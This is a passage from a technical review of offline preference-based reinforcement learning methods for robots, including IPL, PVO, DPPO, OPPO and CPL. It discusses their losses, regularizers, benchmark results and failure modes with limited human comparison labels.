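$$r^* = \arg\min_r\ \big(\text{preference loss of } r + \lambda\,\psi(r)\big),$$

where $\psi$ is the penalty. Their proof covers tasks small enough to list every state and action in a table, and it has two conditions.

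- The reinforcement learning algorithm that supplies the value update must itself converge to the optimal policy when it has a fixed reward.
- The penalised loss must be strictly convex, so that it has only one minimum.

The argument follows from the hidden dynamic programming. Each time training fits $Q$, the implicit reward returns to the same $r^*$, while the policy or the value estimate improves. The optimal reward must be unique, since otherwise each round could settle on a different one. Cho and colleagues note that the usual preference loss is convex but not strictly convex, so it can have several optimal solutions. Adding a squared penalty turns it into logistic regression with a ridge term, which has a single solution for any set of labels.

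That result requires the penalty to cover every possible state-action pair, but in practice it covers only recorded ones. The main version of IPL also fits the first condition poorly. With $\tau$ at 0.7, $V$ lies between the average and the best value of the recorded actions, so even with a perfect reward IQL would generally not find the optimal values. And the theorem concerns $r^*$, which may differ from the person's reward if labels are few or wrong, or if the person judges by regret.

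A two-stage pipeline with the same penalty, and a reward table instead of a network, would arrive at the same $r^*$. We are therefore sceptical of Hejna and Sadigh's claim that IPL keeps reward errors from spreading to $Q$ because it does not learn the reward explicitly. If the labels lead IPL to overrate fidgeting near the drawer, the error will build up in $Q$ just as it does in P-IQL. IPL's advantage is that it needs less tuning, since a single setting, $\lambda$, replaces those for training a reward network.

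### Training without the penalty

Hejna and Sadigh set $\lambda$ to 0 and repeated their experiments on comparisons made by people. "Medium-replay" recordings come from the training of a half-competent controller, and "medium-expert" recordings add data from the end of training. Hopper and walker scores are on a scale where 100 is about expert level, and Robomimic scores are success rates in percent.

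| Recordings | IPL | IPL without penalty | IPL with linex loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 73.6 | 10.4 | 80.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 74.5 | 52.8 | 54.3 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 59.9 | 4.9 | 57.8 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.5 | 58.8 | 75.2 |
| Lifting a cube, skilled operators | 97.6 | 85.2 | 98.4 |
| Lifting a cube, mixed operators | 87.2 | 52.6 | 89.0 |
| Moving a can, skilled operators | 74.8 | 25.4 | 68.6 |
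| Moving a can, mixed operators | 57.6 | 13.8 | 59.0 |

Without the penalty, the average over the eight sets falls from 79 to 38, but Hejna and Sadigh found that moderate changes to its strength, $\lambda$, often had little effect. The linex version scored higher on four of the eight sets but about 20 and 33 points lower on the two medium-expert sets.

They suggest that without the penalty the implicit rewards keep increasing until the estimates of $Q$ explode. The experiment doesn't show whether a drifting level causes this, because the penalty has two other effects. It limits the scale of the rewards. Without it, a network that ranks all of a few hundred pairs correctly can reduce its loss further by doubling all its rewards, which also doubles $Q$. The penalty is also the only term that trains $Q$ on unlabelled steps, so removing it makes the estimates of $Q$ on those steps mere guesses,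 which step 4 still uses as weights. A simple way to separate these explanations would be to penalise only the average reward, not the individual ones.

### Why training can be unstable

Even with the penalty, IPL's scores often peak before the end of training. Hejna and Sadigh reported scores after a million steps to match earlier work, and noted that stopping earlier would have raised some of them, including the one for the hopper on medium-replay data. They attribute the early peaks to $Q$ having to fit the person's preferences and the optimal policy at the same time, so that both the implicit reward and the policy change during training.

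In the single-step example, if an update raises the value of the state after the preferred action from 0.8 to 0.9, that action's implicit reward drops from 0.28 to 0.19, even though $Q$ and the label have not changed. The predicted preference falls from 56% to 54%, and the next update has to raise $Q$ to restore it. Since $V$ depends on $Q$, this changes $V$ again. In the tabular proof these adjustments die out, but neural networks fit each round only partly, and an update for one state also changes the values of others. CPL avoids this loop because its targets are fixed.

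Stopping training early is hard offline. In a simulator, an engineer can test the policy every few thousand training steps and keep the best version, but on a physical robot each test requires more trials, and the policy may be unsafe. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that future work look for better ways to mix the preference updates with the policy updates.

### Several controllers that share one reward

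*O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) extends IPL to teams of controllers that cooperate on one task, such as separate controllers for different joints of a simulated robot. Each preference label applies to the whole team's behaviour, so the method has to estimate how much each controller contributed. Each controller has its own small $Q$ and value functions, and a mixing network combines these into a team $Q$ and $V$ by weighted sums. The implicit reward is computed from the team's functions, and the team's advantage then weights the behaviour cloning of each controller.

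Bui and colleagues prove that the preference objective is concave when the mixing is linear, and that this no longer holds for a two-layer mixing network. Their result is best understood as concavity in the individual $Q$-functions and in the mixing weights separately, because the score multiplies one by the other. Their penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}r^2 - r$, also differs from IPL's. It is smallest when the implicit reward $r$ is 1, so it sets the reward level at another arbitrary point.

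The tests of O-MAPL used three simulated robots with 1,000 comparisons each. In each comparison, a program chose the segment from the better set of recordings. On the hopper, O-MAPL achieved a return of 1,114, compared with 782 when each controller ran IPL independently and 847 when the mixing weights were fixed at 1. On the other two robots, it beat the fixed-weight version by only about 2%, well within the variation between runs. Independent IPL did slightly worse than behaviour cloning on the hopper and the half-cheetah, which suggests that splitting the credit for a shared judgement matters more than the choice of IPL.

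### Bringing back a reward model to train Q

Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, keep IPL's implicit reward but return to a reward model. Their method, PVO, first fits a reward network $\hat r$ to the comparisons, then trains $Q$ on pairs of unlabelled segments with what they call the value alignment loss:

$$\Big(\sum_{t} r_Q(s_t^1,a_t^1) - \sum_{t} r_Q(s_t^2,a_t^2) - \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1,a_t^1) + \sum_t \hat r(s_t^2,a_t^2)\Big)^2.$$

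The loss trains the implicit rewards to reproduce the difference that the reward model predicts between two whole segments. The updates for $V$ and the policy are the same as in IPL. In practice, Kang and Oh replace the expected value of the next state with the value of the recorded next state, which avoids the need for a model of the robot's motion but lets lucky outcomes affect the implicit reward.

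Kang and Oh hypothesize that the method works because it smooths out errors in the reward model. They reason that comparisons make the model accurate about differences between segments, but its rewards for single steps may be wrong. For example, its reward might be 0.2 too high at one step and 0.2 too low at the next. A standard critic learns from each error separately. In the value alignment loss the two errors cancel, so a $Q$-function with the correct rewards fits just as well as one with the errors.

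They also tested the value alignment loss by itself, using it in place of the critic's usual loss in three offline algorithms, including IQL and XQL. All three improved on eight MetaWorld tasks with 1,000 comparisons generated by a program. Keeping the reward model added little time, since training it took under a minute and the remaining training took more than two hours.

PVO may help explain why IPL collapses without the penalty. Adding a constant to every implicit reward changes neither PVO's value alignment loss nor IPL's preference loss, yet PVO trains stably without a penalty. PVO's targets are finite differences from a fixed reward model, so the scale of the rewards cannot grow indefinitely, and it also trains $Q$ on unlabelled segments. This suggests that runaway scale or untrained regions are a bigger problem for IPL than the arbitrary constant, though MetaWorld's tasks differ from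 the hopper and walker, where the collapse was worst.

Kang and Oh give a guarantee for PVO with finite data, which IPL lacks. To halve the gap between the learned policy and the optimal one, PVO needs about four times as many comparisons and unlabelled segments. For their earlier method, APPO, the bound on unlabelled data grows sixteenfold. However, PVO's guarantee assumes that the recordings cover the behaviour of every candidate policy, while APPO's requires much less coverage. Recordings from a few mediocre controllers are unlikely to meet PVO's assumption.

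### Other uses of the word "value"

In related work on language models, Huang, Wang and colleagues (*Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, 2026) train a value model in advance to predict how promising a partial answer is, instead of first training a reward model and then learning values from it. They argue that this makes the later reinforcement learning simpler and more stable.

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), "value function" means something closer to a reward model. A person stops a robot and demonstrates a better continuation, and the method turns the behaviour before and after the interruption into comparisons. The fitted function scores features of a state or a whole trajectory for a candidate goal. Its formula doesn't relate the score of one state to the score of the next, so a reward can't be recovered from it by subtraction, as it can in IPL.

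## Working from a few hundred labels: preference predictors and learned contexts

CPL's convergence theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, but a person can watch only a limited number of clips. Human labels for the D4RL recordings usually come in sets of 100 to 500. One hundred comparisons between pairs of 100-step clips cover at most 20,000 steps, or about 1% of the roughly two million steps in the medium-expert recordings of the simulated hopper.

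Two methods from 2023 also use the unlabelled 99% of the recordings. DPPO trains a network to predict the person's answers, then uses it to label those recordings. Offline preference-guided policy optimization (OPPO) first learns a policy that can reproduce any of the recorded behaviours, so it needs the comparisons only to choose which behaviour to reproduce.

### Predicting the person's answers

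DPPO's predictor is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It computes a vector for every step of a segment, combines these vectors and outputs the probability $\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)$ that the person would prefer the first segment. An and colleagues argue that this is easier than fitting a reward, because the person's answers give the predictor its correct outputs, whereas a reward network has no labels for individual steps. A person might also judge a clip only by one striking moment, and a predictor that reads the whole segment can learn this without expressing it as a sum over steps.

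One hundred examples are still very few for such a network. An and colleagues found that the predictor could give very different answers for two almost identical clips, cut from the same recording a few steps apart. They therefore added a smoothness term to the loss:

$$-\log \hat P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) + \nu\,\big(\hat P(\sigma \succ \sigma') - 0.5\big)^2.$$

Training averages the first term over the person's comparisons and the second over pairs of overlapping segments, $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$, from the unlabelled recordings. The segments in each pair are offset by a random shift with a standard deviation of 20 steps, and the weight $\nu$ is 1. Predicting 90% for an overlapping pair gives a penalty of 0.16, while predicting 60% gives 0.01.

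The term needs no extra labels, but its assumption sometimes fails. If the hopper falls in the last ten steps of a clip, a clip that starts 20 steps earlier leaves out the fall, and a person would see a clear difference between the two. Because the penalty is mild, the comparisons can still outweigh it.

After training the predictor for 10,000 updates, DPPO draws random pairs of segments from the unlabelled recordings and uses the predictor to mark one segment in each pair as preferred. Two million steps contain more than a trillion possible pairs, so DPPO can generate practically unlimited labels, although all of them derive from the same 100 answers.

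### Distance instead of probability

The second stage trains the policy to act more like the preferred segments than like the rejected ones. An and colleagues measure the distance between a policy and a segment as

$$d(\pi,\sigma) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a\sim\pi(\cdot|s_t)}\big[\|\tilde a - a_t\|_2\big],$$

the average straight-line distance between the recorded action and the action that the policy would take in the same state. Training maximises the score

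$$s(\pi,\sigma^+,\sigma^-) = \log\frac{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}}{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}+e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^-)}},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the negated distance as each segment's score. Unlike the 2012 method of Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, DPPO does not need both segments to start in the same state or to come from the policy in training. It measures the distance at recorded states, so it works with any old recordings.

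In the earlier example, a person prefers a segment with actions 0.2 and 0.1 to one with actions 0.8 and 0.6. A deterministic policy that outputs 0 in every state has distances of 0.15 and 0.70 from the two segments, so its score is $-\log(1+e^{-0.55})$, or about −0.46, which corresponds to a probability of 63%.

An and colleagues also approximate the score as $\max\{0,\, d(\pi,\sigma^+) - d(\pi,\sigma^-)\}$, but the printed formula lacks a minus sign. The score is the logarithm of a probability, so it can't be positive, and it should be lower for a policy closer to the rejected segment. With the sign corrected, the approximation gives 0 in the example instead of −0.46, so it is accurate only when the two distances differ by several units.

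The distance behaves differently from CPL's log-density. In the Gaussian example, CPL's loss kept falling as the mean moved below zero, away from all four actions. Under DPPO, a policy that outputs −1 has distances of 1.15 and 1.70. The gap is still 0.55, so moving there doesn't change the loss. An and colleagues break this tie by multiplying the rejected segment's distance by a factor below 1. CPL's bias regularizer derives from this factor.

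The distance is also bounded. If actions lie between −1 and 1, two one-dimensional actions are at most 2 apart, however confident the policy is. A log-density has no lower bound. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the action 0.8 has a log-density of about −31, so a single rejected action could dominate the score for a whole clip. The distance also works for deterministic policies, which have no density. An and colleagues used a deterministic policy because a stochastic one did no better.

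DPPO's bounded average distance cannot capture that one mistake ruined an attempt. Suppose a hand handles a pen perfectly for 99 steps, then drops it with one movement that is 1.0 away from the correct one. In another clip, the hand wobbles by 0.1 at every step but keeps hold of the pen. A person prefers the second clip, but the ideal policy is at an average distance of 0.01 from the first and 0.1 from the second, so the label counts against the ideal policy. CPL could fit this label because the ideal policy can give the movement that drops the pen a tiny probability. DPPO has to rely on other pairs in which the 99 good actions appear in the preferred clip. An and colleagues assume that a desirable policy lies closer to the preferred clip, and they have no counterpart to CPL's convergence theorem.

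### How DPPO performed

An and colleagues tested DPPO on six sets of locomotion recordings from D4RL, two of the Adroit hand with a pen, and two from Franka Kitchen, where a simulated arm with nine degrees of freedom has to open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a light and open a cabinet, in that order. They used 500 comparisons for each of the hopper and half-cheetah medium-replay sets and 100 for every other set. The hopper, walker and pen labels came from Changyeon Kim and colleagues.

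They judged the half-cheetah clips themselves and collected the remaining labels under written rules. In the kitchen, labellers chose the clip that completed more of the required tasks, with further rules for ties. Following such a rule is nearly the same as computing a partial return by hand, so these human labels are probably more consistent than an outsider's impressions would be.

The baseline was Preference Transformer, a two-stage method from Kim and colleagues. Its reward model is a transformer, so the reward for a step can depend on the steps before it. An and colleagues combined Preference Transformer with IQL and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which is designed to underestimate the value of actions absent from the recordings. They also ran both algorithms with the true reward. The table shows average scores over five training runs, on a scale where a random policy scores 0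 and an expert scores 100.

| Recordings | CQL, true reward | IQL, true reward | CQL, reward model | IQL, reward model | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (six sets) | 85.1 | 82.7 | 62.2 | 67.8 | 78.8 |
| Adroit pen (two sets) | 43.3 | 52.6 | 25.0 | 48.0 | 75.7 |
| Franka Kitchen (two sets) | 11.8 | 54.7 | 13.2 | 44.1 | 51.0 |

DPPO had the best average among the methods that learned from comparisons. On the locomotion tasks, about four fifths of its lead over the two-stage method, a reward model with IQL, came from the hopper. The two-stage results also varied much more on the hopper, with a standard deviation of 32 points on the medium-expert recordings, compared with 5 for DPPO. DPPO stayed ahead at every number of labels An and colleagues tested on the hopper. With 200 labels on the medium-replay recordings, the two-stage policy learned to stand still.

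An and colleagues' boldest claim, made in their abstract, is that DPPO beats offline reinforcement learning with the true reward on high-dimensional control. Their only evidence is the pen task, where the hand has 24 action dimensions, compared with 3 to 9 in the other tasks. They conjecture that learning values becomes too hard with that many dimensions. In the kitchen environment, IQL with the true reward outperformed DPPO.

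The lead over CQL on the pen task looks solid, but the lead over IQL is less certain because IQL's scores had a standard deviation of about 37 points across five runs. The number of joints is only one possible explanation. Another is that the recordings include human demonstrations, which may favor a method that stays near them. Cloning the best tenth of the attempts, as ranked by the learned reward, scored 28.4. An and colleagues gave no score for cloning all the recordings, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

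An ablation on the hopper showed that the smoothness term matters but its exact weight does not. A reward model can use the same term, so An and colleagues added it to the baseline. With IQL, this raised the pen average from 48.0 to 51.8 and the kitchen average from 44.1 to 49.4, which is 1.6 points below DPPO. The improved baseline has the same mean and spread on both sets of kitchen recordings, which may be a copying error. If the figures are right, most of DPPO's advantage in the kitchen came from smoother predictions rather than from leaving out the reward model.

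An and colleagues also repeated the experiments with labels from a program that always chose the segment with the higher true reward. DPPO and the reward model with IQL did about as well as with human labels, but the reward model with CQL did much worse. They left out Antmaze, a popular D4RL maze task, because its recordings were made for randomly chosen goals, while the simulator always uses the same goal. After they corrected the simulator, IQL's score on one set of recordings fell from 62.0 to 1.5, even with the true reward.

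### Searching for a context

*Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduces OPPO, a method that does not use a preference predictor. OPPO trains two transformers on the recordings. The first, an encoder, compresses a stretch of behaviour into a context $z$, a vector of 8 or 16 numbers. The second, a policy $\pi(a|s,z)$, learns to reproduce the recorded actions from the states and $z$. Because the same policy has to imitate both good and bad attempts, $z$ must encode which kind of attempt it is.

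The idea extends an earlier method called Decision Transformer, which tells the policy how much total reward to collect. That method needs rewards for training, and an engineer has to choose the target. OPPO searches for its target, the context $z^*$, with the comparisons. It uses the triplet loss

$$\max\big\{\|z^* - z^+\|_2 - \|z^* - z^-\|_2 + m,\ 0\big\},$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the contexts of the preferred and the rejected segment. The margin $m$ is 1, so the loss is zero once $z^*$ lies at least 1 closer to the preferred segment than to the rejected one.

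Suppose, for example, that contexts have two dimensions and $z^*$ starts at (0, 0), with the preferred segment at (1, 0) and the rejected one at (0, 1.5). The distances are 1 and 1.5, so the loss is 0.5. A gradient step moves $z^*$ towards the first point and directly away from the second, for instance to (0.1, −0.1), where the loss is 0.30. Training alternates between minimizing this triplet loss and imitating recordings. The triplet loss also adjusts the encoder, so that it sorts segments by the features that matter to the person. Another term keeps the context vectors from growing. After training, the robot runs $\pi(a|s,z^*)$.

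In their main experiments, Kang and colleagues used 50,000 comparisons per set of recordings, all labelled by a program. OPPO's scores on nine sets of locomotion recordings summed to 718, compared with 715 for Decision Transformer with the true reward and 683 with a learned reward. To test the search, they gave the same policy the context of the best recorded attempt instead of $z^*$, and the sum fell to 582. With the context of the worst attempt, it was 449. The comparisons therefore led to a better context than picking the best recording, which would have required the true reward.

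It is less clear why this context works. Kang and colleagues say that $z^*$ stays close to the context of an expert's attempt, and in seven of the nine sets the expert's context was closer to $z^*$ than at least 70% of the recordings' contexts were. On the walker's medium-replay set, however, about 93% of the recordings' contexts were closer to $z^*$ than the expert's was. On the hopper's medium-expert set, the distances from $z^*$ to the recordings' contexts ranged from 12.4 to 16.4, so the policy runs on a context unlike any it met in training. Letting the triplet loss adjust the encoder as well as $z^*$ seems to help only modestly. When the loss could move only $z^*$, the visible order among the contexts mostly disappeared, but the sum of the scores fell only from 718 to 680.

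#### Results with few labels

Fifty thousand labels is a hundred times as many as a patient person provides. On the hopper, reducing the number to 500 lowered the total score across three sets of recordings from 283 to 251. Kang and colleagues call this robust, but on the medium-replay set the score fell from 89 to 69 and varied widely between runs.

They then switched to the human labels from Kim and colleagues, and OPPO scored 93 on the same medium-replay recordings. A few hundred human labels led to a better score than 50,000 error-free labels. Kang and colleagues don't explain this. The difference may be partly due to chance, since each result comes from only three training runs, or the person may have favored steadiness, which the true reward hardly measures.

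The next table combines their results from human labels with those of An and colleagues. The two groups report considerably different scores for Preference Transformer with IQL.

| Recordings | Two-stage, in An and colleagues | Two-stage, in Kang and colleagues | DPPO | OPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 59.7 | 84.5 | 73.2 | 93.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 67.8 | 69.0 | 107.2 | 107.8 |
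| Walker, medium-replay | 43.3 | 71.3 | 50.9 | 74.9 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 109.8 | 110.1 | 108.6 | 106.4 |

DPPO leads the baseline in the first column by 15 points on average, but leads the stronger baseline in the second by about 1. One reason for the difference may be that An and colleagues used only 100 of the 500 available labels for the walker's medium-replay set, but all 500 for the hopper. OPPO leads the two baselines by 25 and 12 points, respectively.

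OPPO also did well on Robomimic. On recordings from a mixed group of operators, its success rate at moving a can was 87%, compared with 51% for the two-stage method, 56% for IQL with the true reward, and 58% for IPL. A context vector seems well suited to such data because it can separate skilled operators from clumsy ones, whereas an ordinary policy has to average over them. But OPPO's policy also uses up to 20 recent steps as input, while the IQL policies use only the current state, so the architecture may explain part of its advantage.

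### Is the predictor a reward model?

An and colleagues named their paper *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, but DPPO still fits one network to the comparisons and then trains a policy on that network's output. Their published code has a separate command for each stage, and the first stage's script has "preference reward" in its name. The name is weak evidence that the network is a reward model, since they built their code on that of Preference Transformer. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt use the more neutral term "preference model".

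There is a strong mathematical case for calling the preference predictor a reward model. Inverting the logistic function turns any predicted probability into a difference between two scores, so 73% becomes a difference of about one. *SP3O* uses this inversion to obtain differences in return without a reward network. If the predictor scores each segment separately and compares the results, that score is a reward for the whole segment. An and colleagues used their predictor this way in a side experiment on language models. They trained it on 161,000 human comparisons of texts, then used it to label pairs of responses for DPPO and used its output as the reward for the conventional reinforcement learning baseline.

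For a robot, the difference is larger. A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a measure of how much each step contributed, which the predictor does not provide. DPPO also has no critic, so errors cannot accumulate over future steps. If the predictor overrates fidgeting by 0.01 per step, the error over a 100-step clip is limited to one point. That can decide a close comparison, but a clip in which the drawer opens should still win if the person cares enough about it. A predictor that reads both segments together could even rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which no reward can do.

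We think it is fairest to call DPPO a two-stage method that removes per-step rewards and the critic. OPPO is open to a similar objection. It also gives each segment a single number, the distance from $z^*$, which the triplet loss fits to the comparisons, even though Kang and colleagues argue that a single reward number conveys too little of what the person wants. However, OPPO's policy does receive the whole vector, which a reward-based method could not give it.

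The experiments don't show whether DPPO's gains come from dropping per-step rewards, because An and colleagues changed both the first stage and how the policy is trained. A simple test would add up Preference Transformer's rewards over each segment, use the totals to label pairs, and train DPPO's policy on those labels. If the scores held up, the gains would be due to the distance-based loss. The results for PVO, Kang and Oh's method, which keeps a reward model but uses only its differences between whole segments, suggest that this is at least possible.

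*SP3O* avoids a learned predictor by putting each pair to the judge several times and using the share of answers as the probability. If 7 of 10 answers favour one segment, its estimated lead is $\log(7/3)$, or 0.85. At ten answers per pair, a budget of 500 answers covers only 50 pairs. A unanimous result implies an infinite lead, which the program has to cap. *SP3O* also collects new segments as the policy changes, so the laboratory would need to keep both the robot and the judge available throughout training.

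## Training on a limited set of comparisons: failures and corrections

The CPL loss takes only a few lines of code, but with limited data the result depends on choices that the convergence theorem does not settle. A laboratory has to decide which clips to compare, whether to first train the policy to imitate the recordings, and when to stop training. It also has to set the temperature $\alpha$, the bias regularizer $\lambda$, the discount factor and the segment length. The settings published by Hejna and colleagues are a reasonable starting point.

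| Setting | Simulated arm (MetaWorld) | Hopper and walker (D4RL, human labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature $\alpha$ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Bias regularizer $\lambda$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Discount factor in the loss | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the policy | fixed | learned for each action dimension |
| Behaviour cloning first | for 33% to 40% of training | no |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The MetaWorld experiments also used dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each update (25% for numerical state inputs, 50% for images). Dropout helped every method tested.

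### Choosing clips and pairs

The loss can make a bad action less likely only if that action occurs in a recording, so the recordings need some variety. Hejna and colleagues added random noise to the controllers' actions while recording and started the arm from different positions. The success rate of the recorded attempts ranged from 16% for pressing a button to 60% for opening a drawer.

A laboratory with a limited number of labels can compare many clips once each or fewer clips repeatedly. CPL seems to benefit from repetition. Hejna and colleagues kept 5,000 segments fixed and increased the number of comparisons per segment, which improved the results on five of six tasks (the exception was sliding a plate). A program supplied the extra labels, but a person can get a similar effect by sorting clips. About 550 answers are enough to put 100 clips in order, and the order implies a label for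 all 4,950 pairs. The same number of answers on separate pairs would cover 1,100 clips. However, one mistaken answer during sorting can misplace a clip relative to many others, and 100 clips may miss situations that matter.

### Cloning the recordings first

On MetaWorld, training began with behaviour cloning on all the compared segments, preferred or not. The cloning helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Hejna and colleagues suggest it helps where actions outside the recordings are especially harmful, but they give no rule for recognising such tasks in advance. Cloning needs no preference labels, so a laboratory can train one policy with it and one without.

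### Temperature, segment length and discount

With a fixed variance, the policy network outputs only a mean action $\pi(s)$, and Hejna and colleagues replaced the log-probability with $-\|\pi(s)-a\|^2$. This makes CPL closely related to DPPO, which averages unsquared distances instead of summing squared ones.

Suppose the policy matches the preferred clip exactly and differs from the rejected clip by 0.3 at every step. Over 64 steps with $\alpha$ at 0.1, the gap between the scores is 0.576, so the policy gives the label a probability of 64%. With clips of 16 steps the probability drops to 54%, and with 64 steps and $\alpha$ at 1 it rises to 99.7%. An engineer who changes the clip length therefore has to reconsider $\alpha$ too. If $\alpha$ is too high, the loss drops almost to zero before the policy has moved far, and the robot behaves much as it did after cloning. If $\alpha$ is too low,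 the policy has to exaggerate the differences between clips to fit the labels, which is likely to produce large, abrupt movements.

On the drawer task, Hejna and colleagues found that CPL generally did well with every value of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ they tried, although more tuning, particularly of $\lambda$, would have improved it further. They also varied the segment length on this task while keeping the number of comparisons at 10,000, but they published only a plot of the results and drew no conclusion. Longer segments give the person labeling them more context, but they spread one label over more actions and need more GPU memory. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (2026) reduces memory use by evaluating the loss once per block of actions.

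The discount factor matters less to CPL than its listing as a known limitation suggests. The loss uses it only to weight the steps within a segment. The judge's own discounting of later rewards already affects the optimal advantages, and therefore the labels. If the judge discounts by 0.99 and the engineer uses 1, the last step of a 64-step segment gets a weight of 1 instead of 0.53, and the average weight is 1 instead of 0.74. Random cutting puts each situation early in some segments and late in others, so the learned advantages should be about a quarter too small overall, with little effect on which action is best.

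A judge with a discount factor of 0.9 would be a bigger problem, because about 65% of the weight then falls on the first ten steps and the loss would give credit to later steps that the judge almost ignored. This problem is hard to see in the training curve, since a flexible policy can fit the labels anyway. Testing two or three discount factors on held-out comparisons is an easy check, though Hejna and colleagues did not report one. Relatedly, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that derivations starting from partial return have to set the discount factor to 0 arbitrarily, and they consider avoiding this an advantage of the regret model.

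### A variance that shrinks to nothing

For the hopper and walker, the policy also learned its variance, which is riskier because a log-density has no upper limit. In the earlier Gaussian example, with the mean at 0 and $\alpha$ at 1, reducing the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1 widens the gap between the two segments' scores from 1.9 to 47.5, and reducing it to 0.01 widens the gap to 4,750. Training can therefore bring the loss close to zero by reducing the standard deviation without moving the mean.

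Contradictory labels would stop this collapse, because a very narrow policy incurs an enormous loss on the label it gets wrong. But a few hundred answers may contain no contradictions in some parts of the task. The bias regularizer can make the collapse worse because it gives the rejected segment's log-density only half weight, so a policy that fits both segments closely lowers its loss by becoming narrower around both.

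The standard deviation of the policy's actions falls steadily while the training loss is very low, and then the loss on held-out comparisons spikes sharply. If the robot samples its actions, its movements become nearly identical from one attempt to the next. Holding the variance constant, as in the MetaWorld experiments, removes the problem. Setting a lower limit on the standard deviation is a milder option. Hejna and colleagues found a limit of 0.5 crucial for one of their baselines, an online reinforcement learning algorithm.

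### Many policies fit the same comparisons

Even with a fixed variance, the main difficulty with limited data remains: a policy can fit the comparisons as well as possible and still favor actions nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues illustrate this with a single state and three actions. A person compares only the first two and prefers each half the time. A policy with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) has an average loss of 0.693, the lowest possible on these labels. The policy (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) has the same loss, because only the ratio of the first two probabilities matters, but it takes the unjudged third action 80% of the time.

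Normalization doesn't rule this out, because a policy can lower the log-probabilities of all the recorded actions and give the freed probability to an action outside the data. Hejna and colleagues show that the same construction works in any task with a finite set of actions, provided the affected states have an unrecorded action. Five hundred comparisons between 64-step clips contain up to 64,000 recorded actions, but they place at most 500 independent constraints on the log-probabilities.

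The loss curve can't reveal the failure, because the tied policies have the same loss. Held-out comparisons may not reveal it either if they involve the same kinds of actions. The average log-probability of the recorded actions is more useful. If it falls for both preferred and rejected clips, the policy is shifting probability to actions that weren't recorded. On the robot, the failure appears as a movement found in none of the recordings, often followed by worse ones as the arm reaches unfamiliar positions.

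### Breaking the tie with the bias regularizer

Hejna and colleagues broke the tie with the factor that An and colleagues had applied to the rejected segment's distance in DPPO. In CPL, it multiplies the rejected segment's score:

$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S(\sigma^+)-\lambda S(\sigma^-))}}, \qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and $\alpha$ at 1, the loss in the three-action example becomes 0.881 for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 1.426 for (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), so training now favours the policy that stays with the judged actions.

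Hejna and colleagues state the principle as a proposition. If two comparisons have the same ordinary loss under a fixed policy, the one whose segments are more probable under that policy has the lower regularized loss. The proof is that raising both scores by $\delta$ raises $S(\sigma^+)-\lambda S(\sigma^-)$ by $(1-\lambda)\delta$. The same calculation ranks two policies on one comparison, which is the case that matters during training.

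The proposition breaks ties, but it doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays close to the recordings. Suppose a policy with a fixed variance has the same mean $\mu$ in every state. For a single comparison, the regularized loss is then lowest at

$$\mu = \bar a^+ + \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(\bar a^+ - \bar a^-),$$

where $\bar a^+$ and $\bar a^-$ are the average actions in the preferred and the rejected segment. In the Gaussian example, these averages are 0.15 and 0.7. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 the mean settles at −0.4, which overshoots the preferred actions by the full distance between the two averages. With $\lambda$ at 0.75 it settles at −1.5. With $\lambda$ at 0, the policy just clones the preferred segment, and with $\lambda$ at 1 the mean never settles.

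Other comparisons in similar states usually limit this overshoot. They don't limit it in a state that occurs only in rejected segments, because moving away from the rejected action there lowers the loss for any $\lambda$ above zero. In sparse data, where each segment appears in one comparison, half the segments are only ever rejected, while in a full ranking only the worst segment loses every comparison. This may partly explain why CPL benefits from repeated comparisons.

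### Behaviour cloning as a penalty

A laboratory can also keep the cloning loss during preference training. The variant CPL (BC) minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(a|s)\big],$$

where the average runs over recorded actions and Hejna and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1. In the three-action example, the total is 1.386 for the policy that keeps to the judged actions and 2.996 for the other, a wider separation than the bias regularizer gives. The penalty also protects states that occur only in rejected segments, though it does so by pulling the policy back towards the rejected actions. Hejna and colleagues preferred the bias regularizer because it performed best in their experiments. A reference policy, as in CPL (KL), leaves the tie in place.

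Other work on control suggests that preference losses often need a cloning term. In a driving simulator, *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) trained a policy on pairs of good and bad actions while also cloning an expert's demonstrations. The policy performed worse without the cloning term. It also did poorly when trained only by cloning the good actions from the pairs, so the contrast with bad actions also helped.

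The drawback of such a term is that it holds the robot to its old behavior. In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) taught a simulated arm to pass obstacles on the left, which it initially did in 20% of attempts. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a baseline that adds a cloning term to a variant of DPO, reached 69% with correct labels, compared with 88% for their own method. They say CPO failed to steer the arm effectively and think the cloning term is the likely cause. Their description seems too harsh, because CPO still raised the rate by 49 percentage points.

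In the same experiments, Vatsa and colleagues found that the arm kept its original behaviour when the penalty for leaving the reference policy was weighted too heavily. When the weight was very low, the arm moved less smoothly and hit obstacles.

### When preferred actions also become less likely

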